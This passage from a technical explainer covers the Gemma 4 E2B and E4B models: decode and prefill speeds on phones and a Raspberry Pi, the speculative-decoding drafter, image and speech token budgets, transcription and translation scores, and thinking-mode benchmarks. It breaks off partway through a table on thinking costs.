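Many packages don't support the full context length. Google's package of E2B for LiteRT-LM takes at most 32,000 tokens, and Arm's conversion takes only 1,024. For questions about a long document, an app built on E2B usually works better if it searches for the relevant passages and puts only those in the prompt. E4B is a more reasonable choice when the answer depends on connecting facts from different parts of the text.

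## Speed on phones, laptops and single-board computers

In prefill, the chip uses each weight it fetches for many tokens at once, so calculation takes up most of the time. In decode, it has to fetch the core weights again for every token. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second, therefore sets a limit on decode speed:

$$\text{tokens per second} \le \frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

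Take E2B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a credit card. *LLM-assisted Agentic Edge Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists its memory as LPDDR4X-4267, which makes 4,267 million transfers per second. If each transfer carries 4 bytes, the bandwidth is 17.1 GB per second. E2B's text weights take up 0.79 GB in Google's mobile format, according to Hugging Face, and the processor reads all of them for every token. The per-layer embeddings and the KV cache of a short text add only about 1%, so we can ignore them:

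$$\frac{17.1}{0.79} \approx 21.6 \text{ tokens per second}$$

Google measured 7.6 tokens per second on the Pi, about a third of the limit. Programs rarely use a memory chip's full bandwidth, and the Pi's processor also has to unpack the compressed weights before it can multiply with them. The rule therefore gives a maximum speed, and the actual speed can be much lower.

### Google's measurements

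Google measured the speed of both models with LiteRT-LM. Each test used a 1,024-token prompt and a 256-token answer, with no drafter. The times to the first token exclude the time taken to load the model.

| Device and chip | E2B prefill | E2B decode | E2B first token | E4B prefill | E4B decode | E4B first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy S26 Ultra, main processor | 557 | 47 | 1.8 s | 195 | 18 | 5.3 s |
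| Galaxy S26 Ultra, graphics chip | 3,808 | 52 | 0.3 s | 1,293 | 22 | 0.8 s |
| iPhone 17 Pro, main processor | 532 | 25 | 1.9 s | 159 | 10 | 6.5 s |
| iPhone 17 Pro, graphics chip | 2,878 | 56 | 0.3 s | 1,189 | 25 | 0.9 s |
| Intel Lunar Lake laptop, graphics chip | 3,751 | 48 | 0.3 s | 1,202 | 25 | 0.9 s |
| MacBook Pro M4 Max, graphics chip | 7,835 | 160 | 0.1 s | 2,560 | 101 | 0.4 s |
| Raspberry Pi 5, main processor | 133 | 8 | 7.8 s | 51 | 3 | 20.5 s |

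Prefill and decode speeds are in tokens per second.

On the Galaxy, the graphics chip processes prompts for E2B seven times as fast as the main processor but decodes only 11% faster. The two chips share memory, so faster arithmetic does little to speed up decoding. On the iPhone, the graphics chip decodes more than twice as fast as the main processor, so something other than the shared memory must be slowing the main processor.

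On the Galaxy's graphics chip, a whole test takes about 5 seconds with E2B and 12 seconds with E4B. On the Raspberry Pi, it takes about 40 seconds with E2B and more than a minute and a half with E4B. People read roughly five tokens per second, so once it starts writing, E2B on a Pi can produce text faster than people read, but E4B can't. Thinking mode makes the wait longer.

The model card *gemma 4 E4B it litert lm* lists E4B's text weights at 2.24 GB, which is 2.8 times the size of E2B's. By the bandwidth rule, E2B should decode up to 2.8 times as fast as E4B, and on the two phones it is 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast. For the versions built into Android, Google says E2B is three times as fast, according to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026).

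### Independent measurements

The phones Google tested are recent flagships. In *Taking a look at Gemma 4 E2B (QAT)*, pt13762104 (2026) ran the same E2B package on a Dimensity 9000+, a phone chip from 2022. Its GPU reached 875 tokens per second in prefill, about a quarter of the Galaxy's speed, and 19 in decode, about a third. That is still fast enough for a chat, with a wait of just over a second for a 1,024-token prompt.

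Longer texts slow the model down. In llama.cpp, with the phone's main processor at full speed, decode fell from 18 to 14 tokens per second once the context held 4,096 tokens, and prefill fell from 104 to 54. Google's tests use a quarter of that length, so the model will probably run slower than the table shows in apps that give it long documents.

The same tests show that reading fewer bytes doesn't always make decoding faster. On an Nvidia GTX 1660 Ti graphics card, Google's mobile version of E2B decoded at 99 tokens per second, while the Q4_0 version, which reads more data per token, reached 113 to 119 in llama.cpp. Lowering the card's clock speed cut the mobile version's decode speed by 20%, which suggests that calculation limited its speed. The card has plenty of bandwidth, so unpacking 2-bit weights probably takes more time than their smaller size saves.

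The best independent evidence for E4B comes from *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes an offline medical app for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. On a flagship phone, E4B took a median of about 43 seconds to produce a full answer on the main processor and 19 on the graphics chip. It generated about 13 tokens per second on the graphics chip, well below the 22 that Google measured on the Galaxy. The app adds retrieved medical passages to each question, so its prompts are closer to real use than a benchmark's. Speed was less of an obstacle for the developers than finding phones with enough memory and a compatible graphics chip.

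On a Mac with Apple's basic M5 chip, E4B decodes at about 40 tokens per second, according to a user's result on oMLX's *gemma-4-e4b-it*.

### Heat and battery drain

A 256-token answer takes about 5 seconds on the Galaxy, which is too short to show how heat affects the phone's speed. Phones have no fan, so when they overheat, the operating system lowers the chips' clock speeds. Google's tables contain no temperature or energy figures. The studies below used other small models, but heat limits depend mainly on the device.

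*LLM Inference at the Edge* (2026) tested phones with requests one second apart. The iPhone quickly went from its normal state to "hot", while a Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed gradually and settled at a steady speed. The Galaxy settled only with the screen off and a short context. In earlier runs with less careful settings, its graphics chip dropped to its minimum speed. These slowdowns matter most for an assistant that runs constantly, because an app that answers a question every few minutes gives the phone time to cool.

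*HybridInfer* (2026) reports that the test phone's software began to crash under sustained use, with failures in the graphics driver and on long prompts. The same crashes happened when the phone was cool, so heat was only part of the cause. The tests used MLC-LLM, a different program from LiteRT-LM, and the crashes may be due more to that program and the phone's driver than to small models in general.

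A Raspberry Pi also needs good cooling. In *Seeing at the Edge* (2026), a small image-and-text model on a Pi 5 heated the processor to about 84 °C, and the processor began to throttle after 14 to 17 minutes. Decode speed fell by 24%. If E2B slowed by the same proportion, it would drop from 7.6 to about 5.8 tokens per second.

Occasional questions to E2B would hardly affect a phone's battery, but an hour of continuous generation would use about a quarter of it. This rough estimate assumes that the phone draws 5 watts, though a phone under full load can draw more. At 52 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes 5.8 seconds and uses 29 joules. A flagship's battery holds about 19 watt-hours, or 68,000 joules, so 1% of the charge is enough for about 23 answers.

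*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) points out that overheating can also increase total energy use, because each answer takes longer. But a chip slowed by heat draws less power, so whether a hot phone uses more energy per answer depends on how much of its power goes to parts that don't slow down, such as the screen.

### How the drafter works

In May, Google released a drafter for each Gemma 4 model then available. The drafter guesses several tokens, and the main model checks them all at once, a method called speculative decoding. It works because decode leaves the chip with spare computing capacity. Checking four tokens requires about as much memory traffic as writing one, since the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for all four.

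E2B's drafter has 76 million parameters, about 3% of the main model's effective count. Galgani, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Robust Drafting with Multi-Token Prediction*, describe how it works:

1. E2B produces a token in the usual way. Its last layer outputs 1,536 numbers that reflect the text so far.
2. The drafter joins these to the new token's embedding, which also has 1,536 numbers, and a matrix reduces the combined list to 256.
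3. The 256 numbers pass through four small transformer layers. Three use local attention and one uses global attention, and all of them read keys and values that E2B has already stored.
4. The drafter scores possible next tokens and picks one.
5. To draft another token, it expands its 256 output numbers back to 1,536, joins them to the embedding of the token it has just picked, and returns to the reduction in step 2.
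6. After three or four drafts, E2B checks them in one pass. It keeps the drafts up to the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own.

Google's drafter saves time and memory by reading E2B's cache. An independent small model would have to process the whole prompt and store its own keys and values. It would also start from the text alone, without the results of E2B's processing.

Scoring the vocabulary is a large part of the drafter's work. Its output table holds 256 numbers for each of 262,144 tokens, which accounts for 67 million of its 76 million parameters. To avoid using the whole table for every draft, Google sorted the tokens into 2,048 clusters of 128. The drafter scores the clusters, picks the best 32, and scores only the 4,096 tokens in them. This takes about 43 times fewer multiplications than scoring every token, and the selected clusters contain the right token more than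 97% of the time.

The shortcut brings little benefit on the Pixel 11's AI chip. Galgani and colleagues found that it cut drafting time by about a fifth, but E2B and E4B then accepted slightly fewer drafts, and the overall gain was only 1%.

### Why checking keeps the quality the same

The simplest case is a model that always picks the most likely token. Grootendorst uses the proverb "Actions speak louder than words" as an example. If the drafter proposes "louder than pens", the main model accepts "louder" and "than" and replaces "pens" with "words". Rejected tokens waste some computation but never reach the user.

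Most chat programs pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the check has to preserve those probabilities too. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, showed how to do this. Let $q$ be the probability that the drafter gave its token and $p$ the probability that the main model gives it. The program accepts the token with probability

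$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

If the main model rejects the token, it samples a replacement from the tokens to which it gave a higher probability than the drafter did, with each token's chance proportional to the difference.

Suppose the drafter gives "glass" a probability of 60% and "cup" 40%, while E2B gives them 30% and 70%. The drafter proposes "glass" 60% of the time, and the program accepts half of those proposals, so "glass" appears 30% of the time. The program replaces the other half with "cup" and accepts every "cup" the drafter proposes, so "cup" appears 70% of the time. Both figures match E2B's probabilities.

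The proof holds for any drafter, however bad, so Google's *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction* promises "the exact same quality". Answers could still differ occasionally, because a chip may round numbers slightly differently when it processes several tokens together, but there is no reason for these differences to make answers worse.

### How much faster the drafter makes the models

The gain depends on how often the main model accepts a draft. If it accepts each one with probability $\alpha$, and the drafter proposes $\gamma$ tokens at a time, Leviathan and colleagues give the average number of tokens per check as:

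$$\frac{1 - \alpha^{\gamma + 1}}{1 - \alpha}$$

With 70% acceptance and four drafts, the average number of tokens per check is $(1 - 0.7^5) / 0.3$, or about 2.8. The formula assumes that every draft has the same chance of being accepted, which isn't quite true, but the result is close. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, Galgani and colleagues measured an average of 2.71 tokens per check for E2B with four drafts.

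The speed-up is smaller than the number of tokens per check because drafting takes time and a check takes somewhat longer than an ordinary step. E2B ran 1.97 times as fast on the H100, so each round of drafting and checking took nearly 40% longer than producing one token normally.

| Chip | Drafts per check | E2B speed-up | E4B speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 4 for E2B, 9 for E4B | 1.97× | 2.33× |
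| Galaxy S26 Ultra, graphics chip | 3 | 1.69× | 2.18× |
| Pixel 11, AI chip | 3 | 1.92× | 1.98× |

Google's *Accelerating Gemma 4* (2026) advertised "up to a 3x speedup" for the family. Galgani and colleagues measured a speedup that large only for the 31B model, which ran 3.14 times as fast on two H100s. A phone user should expect about twice the speed or a little less.

Google's figure for phones, a speedup of up to 2.2 times, is also easy to misread. *Blazing fast on-device GenAI with LiteRT-LM* (Zhu, Chen and Iyengar, 2026) gives E2B's normal speed on the Galaxy as 52 tokens per second, then mentions the 2.2 without naming a model. The 2.2 matches E4B's result, so it doesn't support a figure of 114 tokens per second (52 times 2.2) for E2B. With the drafter, E4B runs at roughly the speed of E2B without one, which makes the larger model more practical on a phone.

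The speed-up also varies with the task and the chip. Hugging Face lists these decode speeds for E2B on the Galaxy, in tokens per second:

| Task | Graphics chip | Main processor |
|---|---|---|
| No drafter, average of all tasks | 51.5 | 40.7 |
| Summarising a text, with drafter | 91.7 | 47.5 |
| Changing a text's tone, with drafter | 87.4 | 47.1 |
| Writing code, with drafter | 84.4 | 36.3 |
| Free-form writing, with drafter | 66.5 | 38.1 |

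The drafter can predict summaries and rewrites more easily than free-form text because they reuse many words from the prompt. The CPU gains much less from drafting than the GPU because it has less spare computing capacity. At prefill speed, the CPU takes about 7 milliseconds to process four tokens, a third of the time it normally needs to generate one, while the GPU takes about 1 millisecond to process four.

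On the main processor, the drafter made E2B slower at free-form writing and code. Google warns about free-form writing in its documentation but calls the drafter "highly valuable" for code, which these figures contradict. The comparison is imperfect because the speed without a drafter is an average over all tasks, but developers should still test code generation before turning the drafter on.

Developers can also adjust how many tokens the drafter proposes in each round. Longer drafts save more time when the text is predictable but waste more when it isn't. The software in Google's *Gemma 4 Multi-Token Prediction (MTP) using Hugging Face Transformers* can adjust the number as it runs, adding two tokens after the model accepts a whole draft and removing one after any rejection. If developers retrain E4B for a special task, the drafter's guesses no longer match the model's unless they retrain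 the drafter too. Galgani and colleagues found that retraining the drafter reduced the number of checks by a factor of up to 1.83.

Google also claims that the drafter saves battery. With 70% acceptance and four drafts, the main model does about 1.8 times as much calculation per token, because it also processes drafts it then rejects. But it reads its weights 2.8 times less often, and moving data usually takes more energy than calculating with it, so a saving is plausible. *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction* (Cohen and Ramanovich, 2026) reports lower energy use from a similar drafter for Gemini Nano on Pixel phones, but gives no figures.

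### The version for the Pixel's Tensor chip

The E2B version that Google presented in July runs on the AI part of the Pixel 10's Tensor G5 chip. An AI chip consists largely of integer multipliers, which suits prefill. Using it also leaves the graphics chip free to draw the screen. But it shares the phone's memory with the other chips, so memory bandwidth still limits decode speed.

Google has published no speeds for this version. Its announcement describes only demonstrations, and the model card has a file for the Tensor G5 but no Pixel in its speed tables. The closest result on the card is for Qualcomm's AI chip, the Dragonwing IQ8, on which E2B reaches 3,747 tokens per second in prefill, almost as many as on the Galaxy's graphics chip, but only 32 in decode.

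In November, Galgani and colleagues tested the newer Pixel 11, but they reported only how much the drafter helped, not how many tokens per second the phone produced. Their results show that a Pixel's AI chip has enough spare capacity to check drafts with little added delay, since the drafter helped E2B more there than on the Galaxy's graphics chip.

The Tensor version may also read more data per token, because its package is about 0.5 GB larger than the general one. Storing E2B's 2-bit text weights at 4 bits would account for nearly 0.4 GB of the difference, and Galgani and colleagues used 4-bit models on the Pixel 11. If the Pixel 10 version also uses 4-bit weights, it reads about 1.2 GB per token instead of 0.79 GB, which lowers its maximum decode speed by a third, but it might give better answers than the 2-bit version.

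An AI chip may not save energy, despite its marketing. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) tested other small models on phones and found that AI chips often decoded more slowly than the main processor or graphics chip, and could use two to four times as much energy doing so. In *Seeing at the Edge*, an AI chip attached to the Raspberry Pi stayed below 56 °C and never slowed down. Both findings can be true, because a chip can draw little power and stay cool but still use a lot of energy per token if it takes a long time to generate each one.

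AI chips also need their own model files. Hugging Face lists separate E2B packages for the Tensor G5, two Intel chips and two Qualcomm chips, and the Tensor version supports only four Pixel 10 models. A developer who wants to reach most Android phones still needs the general package, which runs on the main processor or graphics chip.

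## Image and speech input

E2B and E4B use separate encoders to turn images and speech into soft tokens. Google DeepMind kept both encoders' weights fixed while it pre-trained the language models.

### How an image becomes soft tokens

1. The software resizes the image and cuts it into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a patch consists of 768 numbers.
2. The patches pass through the encoder's 16 transformer layers. A text token can draw only on earlier tokens, but a patch can draw on every other patch in the image.
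3. The encoder averages each block of 3 × 3 neighbouring patches into one soft token, which therefore covers 48 × 48 pixels.
4. A matrix converts each soft token to the width of the language model.

A patch's place in the sequence doesn't show where it was in the image. The fifth patch is in the middle of the second row if the grid is three patches wide, but at the start of that row if the grid is four wide. Grootendorst explains that the encoder therefore uses half of a patch's numbers to mark its horizontal position and half to mark its vertical position. This lets the models take wide and tall images whole. According to AI Engineer, Gemma 3 split such images into squares and processed the squares one after another.

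### Resizing an image to fit the budget

Developers choose a budget of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 soft tokens per image. The algorithm in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* calculates how much to scale an image of height $H$ and width $W$ so that it would use the whole budget $N$:

$$f = \sqrt{\frac{N \times 48^2}{H \times W}}$$

For a 1920 × 1080 screenshot and a budget of 280, $f$ is about 0.558, which gives an ideal size of 1071 × 602 pixels. Both sides must be multiples of 48, so the algorithm rounds them down to 1056 × 576. The resized screenshot has 66 × 36 = 2,376 patches, which become 22 × 12 = 264 soft tokens.

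Rounding the two sides separately squashes this screenshot vertically by about 3%. The published algorithm has no padding step, although Grootendorst writes that the software pads images that don't fit the grid.

The same calculation for the other budgets shows what happens to small text:

| Budget | Size of the resized screenshot | Soft tokens | Height of a letter that was 20 pixels tall |
|---|---|---|---|
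| 70 | 528 × 288 | 66 | 5 pixels |
| 140 | 720 × 384 | 120 | 7 pixels |
| 280 | 1056 × 576 | 264 | 11 pixels |
| 560 | 1488 × 816 | 527 | 15 pixels |
| 1,120 | 2112 × 1200 | 1,100 | 22 pixels |

At the largest budget, the algorithm slightly enlarges the screenshot, which adds no detail but spreads each letter over more patches. A photo of 4000 × 3000 pixels still shrinks to 1824 × 1344.

### What a smaller budget costs

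Google DeepMind tested the models at two budgets, with thinking mode on. In all but the last row, higher scores are better.

| Test | E2B, 1,120 tokens | E2B, 280 tokens | E4B, 1,120 tokens | E4B, 280 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU Pro (university-level questions with images) | 44.2 | 43.2 | 52.6 | 51.4 |
| MATH-Vision (maths problems with diagrams) | 52.4 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.2 |
| MedXPertQA MM (medical questions with images) | 23.5 | 22.5 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
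| InfographicVQA (questions about infographics) | 63.9 | 44.6 | 70.0 | 54.8 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (document-reading error) | 0.290 | 0.496 | 0.181 | 0.307 |

The smaller budget hardly affects the first three tests, which are difficult mostly because of the reasoning. But E2B loses 19 points on infographics, and its document-reading error, which measures how much of its output would have to change to match the correct text, rises from 0.290 to 0.496. E4B at 280 tokens reads documents about as well as E2B at 1,120.

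Developers can easily get the weaker results by accident. Google DeepMind's model card reports image scores at 1,120 tokens per image, but the documentation page *Gemma4CausalLMPreprocessor layer* lists a default of 280 for Keras, a library for building neural networks. Google's files for E4B also had a default of 280 when lucianommartins proposed the higher setting in *Raise per-image vision soft-token budget from 280 to 1120*.

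Images take longer to process at a larger token budget. At the speeds Google measured for E2B on the main processor of a Galaxy S26 Ultra, prefill takes about 2 seconds for 1,120 soft tokens and half a second for 280. On a Raspberry Pi 5, it takes over 8 seconds for 1,120 tokens and about 2 seconds for 280. The image encoder adds to these times, and it processes four times as many patches at the larger budget. Google DeepMind recommends small budgets for captions, classification and video, and large ones for documents and small print. According to Google's *Vision understanding*, the models may only estimate the number of very small or densely packed objects, even at a high budget.

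An independent test suggests that 280 tokens can be enough for part of a page. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (Alonso and Lapata, 2026) tested seven models, including E4B, on images of single tables from financial documents. The models transcribed the tables almost as well with about 256 tokens as with 1,024, but much worse with fewer than 256. A single table has less text than a full page, so its letters are larger at the same token budget. Apps can therefore save tokens by cropping a photo to the part that matters.

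When images were very small, models misread numbers, became uncertain about them and wrote longer reasoning, which offset some of the token savings. But even at 64 tokens per table, they could usually tell which table a question was about. Alonso and Lapata therefore had the models pick the relevant tables from tiny images, then answer from full-size ones. On documents with typically three tables, this cut E4B's token use by 33% and reduced its accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

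### How speech becomes soft tokens

The audio encoder starts from a mel spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each range of pitches is at each moment. According to Keras' *Gemma4AudioConverter*, the software measures 128 ranges every 10 milliseconds. The ranges are narrower at low pitches, where people can hear smaller differences.

Two convolutions then reduce the number of time steps from 100 per second to 25, so each step covers 40 milliseconds. The steps pass through twelve Conformer layers, which combine attention with further convolutions. Attention relates sounds that are some distance apart, while convolutions detect patterns in neighbouring sounds. As with images, a matrix then converts the results to the width of the language model.

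A second of speech therefore yields 25 soft tokens, which matches the figure in Google's *Audio understanding*. Gemma 3n used 6.25 per second, so the new models get a finer record of the sound but have four times as many tokens to process. English speech at a normal pace comes to only three or four text tokens per second, so in a long conversation an app can save a lot of context by keeping the transcript and dropping the audio.

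An audio clip can last at most 30 seconds, or 750 soft tokens. Google's guide shows one prompt with five recordings to summarize individually, so the limit applies to each clip, not the whole prompt. To transcribe a lecture, an app has to cut it into pieces, preferably at pauses.

Even a Raspberry Pi 5 might be fast enough to transcribe live speech with E2B. At the speeds Google reports, prefill for a full 30-second clip takes about 6 seconds, and generating the transcript of roughly 75 words takes another 13. That leaves about 11 seconds to run the audio encoder before the next clip is ready.

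### Transcription and translation scores

The model card gives average error rates of 0.09 for E2B and 0.08 for E4B on FLEURS, a set of sentences read aloud in many languages. That is about one error in every 11 or 12 words, but the averages are only a rough guide because they count wrong characters instead of wrong words in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* says transcription improved over Gemma 3n by 17% for E2B and 12% for E4B.

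The report also gives BLEU scores for translating speech into English on CoVoST. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| From | Gemma 3n E2B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 3n E4B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 13.9 | 17.9 | 17.4 | 21.9 |
| Japanese | 17.7 | 21.4 | 22.3 | 25.5 |
| French | 35.7 | 39.2 | 38.4 | 41.0 |
| German | 36.5 | 39.2 | 39.1 | 42.0 |
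| Italian | 38.5 | 40.8 | 40.4 | 43.0 |
| Russian | 39.2 | 46.4 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| Spanish | 39.9 | 43.2 | 41.8 | 44.8 |
| **Average** | **31.6** | **35.4** | **34.7** | **38.2** |

Gemma 4's E2B slightly beats Gemma 3n's E4B, despite having a much smaller audio encoder. Translation from Chinese and Japanese is still much weaker than translation from the European languages.

The model card gives lower CoVoST averages, 33.47 for E2B and 35.54 for E4B, and neither document explains the difference. In the report's tests, the models transcribed the speech before translating it. The card's scores may come from a different prompt or selection of languages. The report's figures are better for comparisons with Gemma 3n because they cover both generations.

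The 12B model has no separate audio encoder and takes in raw sound in 40-millisecond pieces. On the six languages other than Chinese, it averages 41.5 in the report, barely above E4B's 41.0, despite having a much larger language model. E4B's audio encoder may be making up for its smaller size, but the two models differ in too many other ways to tell how much the encoder helps.

### Weaker languages and the wrong script

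Rahman (2026), in *Script collapse in multilingual ASR*, tested E2B on ten FLEURS languages and found that it often wrote in the wrong alphabet. With a general prompt, only 6.5% of the characters it wrote for Urdu speech were in the right script. Most of the output was in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, which sounds very similar to Urdu. Naming the language and script in the prompt largely fixed the problem:

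| Language | Right script, general prompt | Right script, language and script named | Change in word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 6.5% | 97.0% | −75.3 points |
| Georgian | 19.5% | 93.0% | −43.4 points |
| Malayalam | 63.5% | 98.0% | −23.9 points |
| Tamil | 70.1% | 96.4% | −15.8 points |
| Pashto | 76.6% | 98.8% | −12.6 points |
| Bengali | 89.3% | 97.1% | −5.0 points |

The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words spoken.

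Developers can run into this problem by copying Google's example code, which asks for a transcription "in its original language", much like Rahman's general prompt. The template in the same guide is safer because it names the language.

Rahman also tested dedicated speech recognisers. Meta's MMS-1B and SeamlessM4T v2 used the right script at least 99% of the time in every language. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 did so in most languages but wrote Malayalam almost entirely in Devanagari. Rahman set the language for Whisper and SeamlessM4T in advance, so comparing them with E2B under the general prompt is unfair to E2B. When the prompt named the language and script, E2B averaged 97.7%, compared with roughly 89% for Whisper large-v3.

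E2B wrote Somali in the correct alphabet with either prompt, but its word error rate for Somali was still high.

### Dialects and telephone audio

*How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (Abdelkhalik, 2026) tested Gemma 4's audio encoder on Saudi and Emirati Arabic. The first version left the encoder's weights unchanged but replaced the language model with a small "reader" trained on Saudi speech. The second version also added 3.1 million trainable parameters inside the encoder and used a larger reader. The table compares both versions' word error rates with those of Cohere Transcribe Arabic, a dedicated speech recogniser with about 2 billion parameters.

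| Speech | Encoder with small reader | Version with added parameters | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi customer-service call | 29.6% | 19.2% | 19.3% |
| The same call, telephone quality | 30.6% | 21.0% | 20.5% |
| Emirati speech | 54.6% | 47.0% | 48.4% |
| Emirati speech, telephone quality | 58.8% | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| Long Saudi recordings | 65.3% | 58.8% | 56.8% |
| Long Saudi recordings, telephone quality | 66.6% | 60.5% | 55.8% |

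With the small reader, the encoder made more word errors than Cohere on every set, but nearly as few character errors on most. It apparently captures the sounds of these dialects well, and much of the remaining difficulty lies in turning them into correct words. With the added parameters, the encoder roughly matched Cohere on the customer-service call and did better on Emirati speech at telephone quality.

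On a separate sample of call-centre recordings, the second version ranked fourth of 15 systems, getting 29.9% of words wrong. Whisper large-v3 got 44.4% wrong, and the best system, OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe, got 18.8% wrong. The sample was small, and one person corrected all the reference transcripts.

These results don't show how accurately E2B itself transcribes Arabic, since the study never used E2B's language model. They also provide little evidence about accuracy in noisy places, because the simulated telephone audio lacks high frequencies but has no added street noise or other voices. The study does suggest that developers who need only transcription and have suitable training data could use the encoder with a small reader and leave out the rest of E2B.

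### Video input and text output

The models can take up to 60 seconds of video at one frame per second. The default budget is 70 soft tokens per frame, so a minute of video takes up to 4,200 tokens. At 1,120 tokens per frame, the same minute could take 67,200. That is more than half of the models' context length and twice what Google's LiteRT-LM package of E2B accepts.

At the default budget, the model probably can't read small captions, and it can miss anything that happens between two frames. Datawhale's *Gemma 4 Model Introduction*, which draws on Hugging Face's tests, notes that the models can follow video even though Google did not explicitly train them on it after pre-training. E2B and E4B can also take the soundtrack along with the frames, but audio is limited to 30 seconds, so an app would have to split the soundtrack of a one-minute video into two clips.

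E2B and E4B produce only text, so an app that answers aloud needs a separate speech program. The models can give the coordinates of an object or a button in an image, but the app has to draw the box around it.

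## Thinking mode and reasoning performance

In thinking mode, a Gemma 4 model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This helps because the model passes every token through the same layers, however hard the question is, so it can do only a limited amount of work per token. To calculate 17 × 24, it can first write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add two numbers that are already in its context. It can also correct an earlier mistake. The app can hide this text, but the user still has to wait while the model generates it at the normal decode speed.

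### Turning thinking on and off

Developers turn thinking on by putting a control token (a special entry in the vocabulary) at the start of the system turn, the part of the prompt with the app's general instructions. Without the token, thinking is off. According to Google DeepMind's model card, when thinking is on, the model writes its reasoning between two markers that open and close a "thought" channel, then writes the final answer. The app can use the markers to separate the reasoning from the answer.

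When thinking is off, the three larger models still write the opening and closing thinking markers, with nothing between them. E2B and E4B skip the markers and start with the answer. A program that finds the answer by looking for the closing marker therefore has to handle the small models differently.

Before the user's next message, the app should delete the thoughts from earlier turns and keep only the answers. If the model calls a function during a turn, the app should keep that turn's thoughts, because the model may need them when the result comes back. If the app kept every thought, 16 answers with 2,000 tokens of thinking each would fill the 32,000 tokens of context that Google's LiteRT-LM package of E2B accepts.

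Deletion also has drawbacks. If the user asks how the model reached an earlier answer, the model can only reconstruct its reasoning. The cached keys and values for that answer also depend on the deleted thoughts, so the software has to process the answer again. Reprocessing a 300-token answer takes about half a second on the main processor of a Galaxy S26 Ultra.

Gemma's thinking mode is either on or off, while OpenAI lets developers choose a level of effort from none to maximum, as *Exstill* (2026) describes. An app built on E2B or E4B can limit thinking by cutting it off after a certain number of tokens.

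### What Google discloses about the training

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes very briefly how the models learned to think. Google DeepMind used a training method similar to Gemma 3's and added thinking mode. For Gemma 3, Google had trained the models to imitate a larger one, then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Google rewarded correct maths answers and working code.

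Google has not disclosed where the reasoning examples came from, which problems it used for reinforcement learning, or whether it trained the small models differently from the large ones. This makes it hard to know whether a weakness in E2B's reasoning comes from its size or its training.

### Scores with thinking on

The table compares the small models with the largest Gemma 4 model and with Gemma 3 27B. All scores are percentages except the Codeforces rating.

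| Test | What it involves | E2B | E4B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 30 competition maths problems | 37.5 | 42.5 | 89.2 | 20.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Programming problems, checked by running the code | 44.0 | 52.0 | 80.0 | 29.1 |
| Codeforces | Rating for competitive programming | 633 | 940 | 2150 | 110 |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific research | 21.0 | 24.0 | 43.0 | 21.0 |
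| GPQA Diamond | 198 graduate-level science questions, multiple choice | 43.4 | 58.6 | 84.3 | 42.4 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | A mix of difficult reasoning tasks | 21.9 | 33.1 | 74.4 | 19.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 60.0 | 69.4 | 85.2 | 67.6 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge in many languages | 67.4 | 76.6 | 88.4 | 70.7 |

E4B leads E2B by 5 points on AIME but by 15 on GPQA Diamond. The AIME gap is less certain because the test has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Google probably averaged several attempts, since a score of 37.5% on one attempt would mean solving 11.25 problems. All its AIME scores are consistent with four attempts at each problem.

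Both models are far behind 31B. E4B's Codeforces rating of 940 is in the site's lowest rank for human programmers, which covers ratings below 1,200.

### Does E2B match Gemma 3 27B?

The report's claim that E2B "roughly matches" Gemma 3 27B is fair for reasoning but overstates E2B's knowledge. E2B is well ahead in competition maths and programming, and the two are about level on GPQA Diamond and SciCode. But E2B is 7.6 points behind on MMLU-Pro and 3.3 behind on MMMLU, which depend more on stored facts. E2B has less room for facts because it has a fifth of the total parameters, and it can't recover facts it never learned by thinking longer.

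The comparison also favors E2B because Gemma 3 27B ran without thinking. The model card labels it "no think", but according to the caption in the technical report, all models used thinking mode unless marked otherwise, and the table doesn't mark Gemma 3. E2B does about a twelfth as much calculation per token as the older model, so it would lose that saving if thinking made its output twelve times as long.

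Independent tests suggest that E2B's improvement over the older Gemma 3 27B doesn't depend mainly on thinking. In April, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, scored Gemma 3 27B at 10 and E2B with thinking on at 15 on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Design for Online's *Gemma 4 E2B (Non-reasoning)* (2026), which republishes the firm's data, gives E2B 12.1 with thinking off, still slightly ahead of Gemma 3 27B.

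The same index allows a direct comparison with Gemma 3n:

| | Gemma 3n | Gemma 4, thinking off | Gemma 4, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 5 | 12.1 | 15.2 |
| E4B | 6 | 14.8 | 18.8 |

With thinking off, each model still made about 70% of its gain over the previous generation. Most of the improvement therefore came from other changes in training and design, though these scores can't show which ones.

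### What thinking adds in the same model

Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2026), in *Rotate2Think*, tested E4B with thinking off and on and counted the tokens it wrote:

| Test | Score, off | Score, on | Tokens per problem, off | Tokens per problem, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 3,438 | 6,968 |
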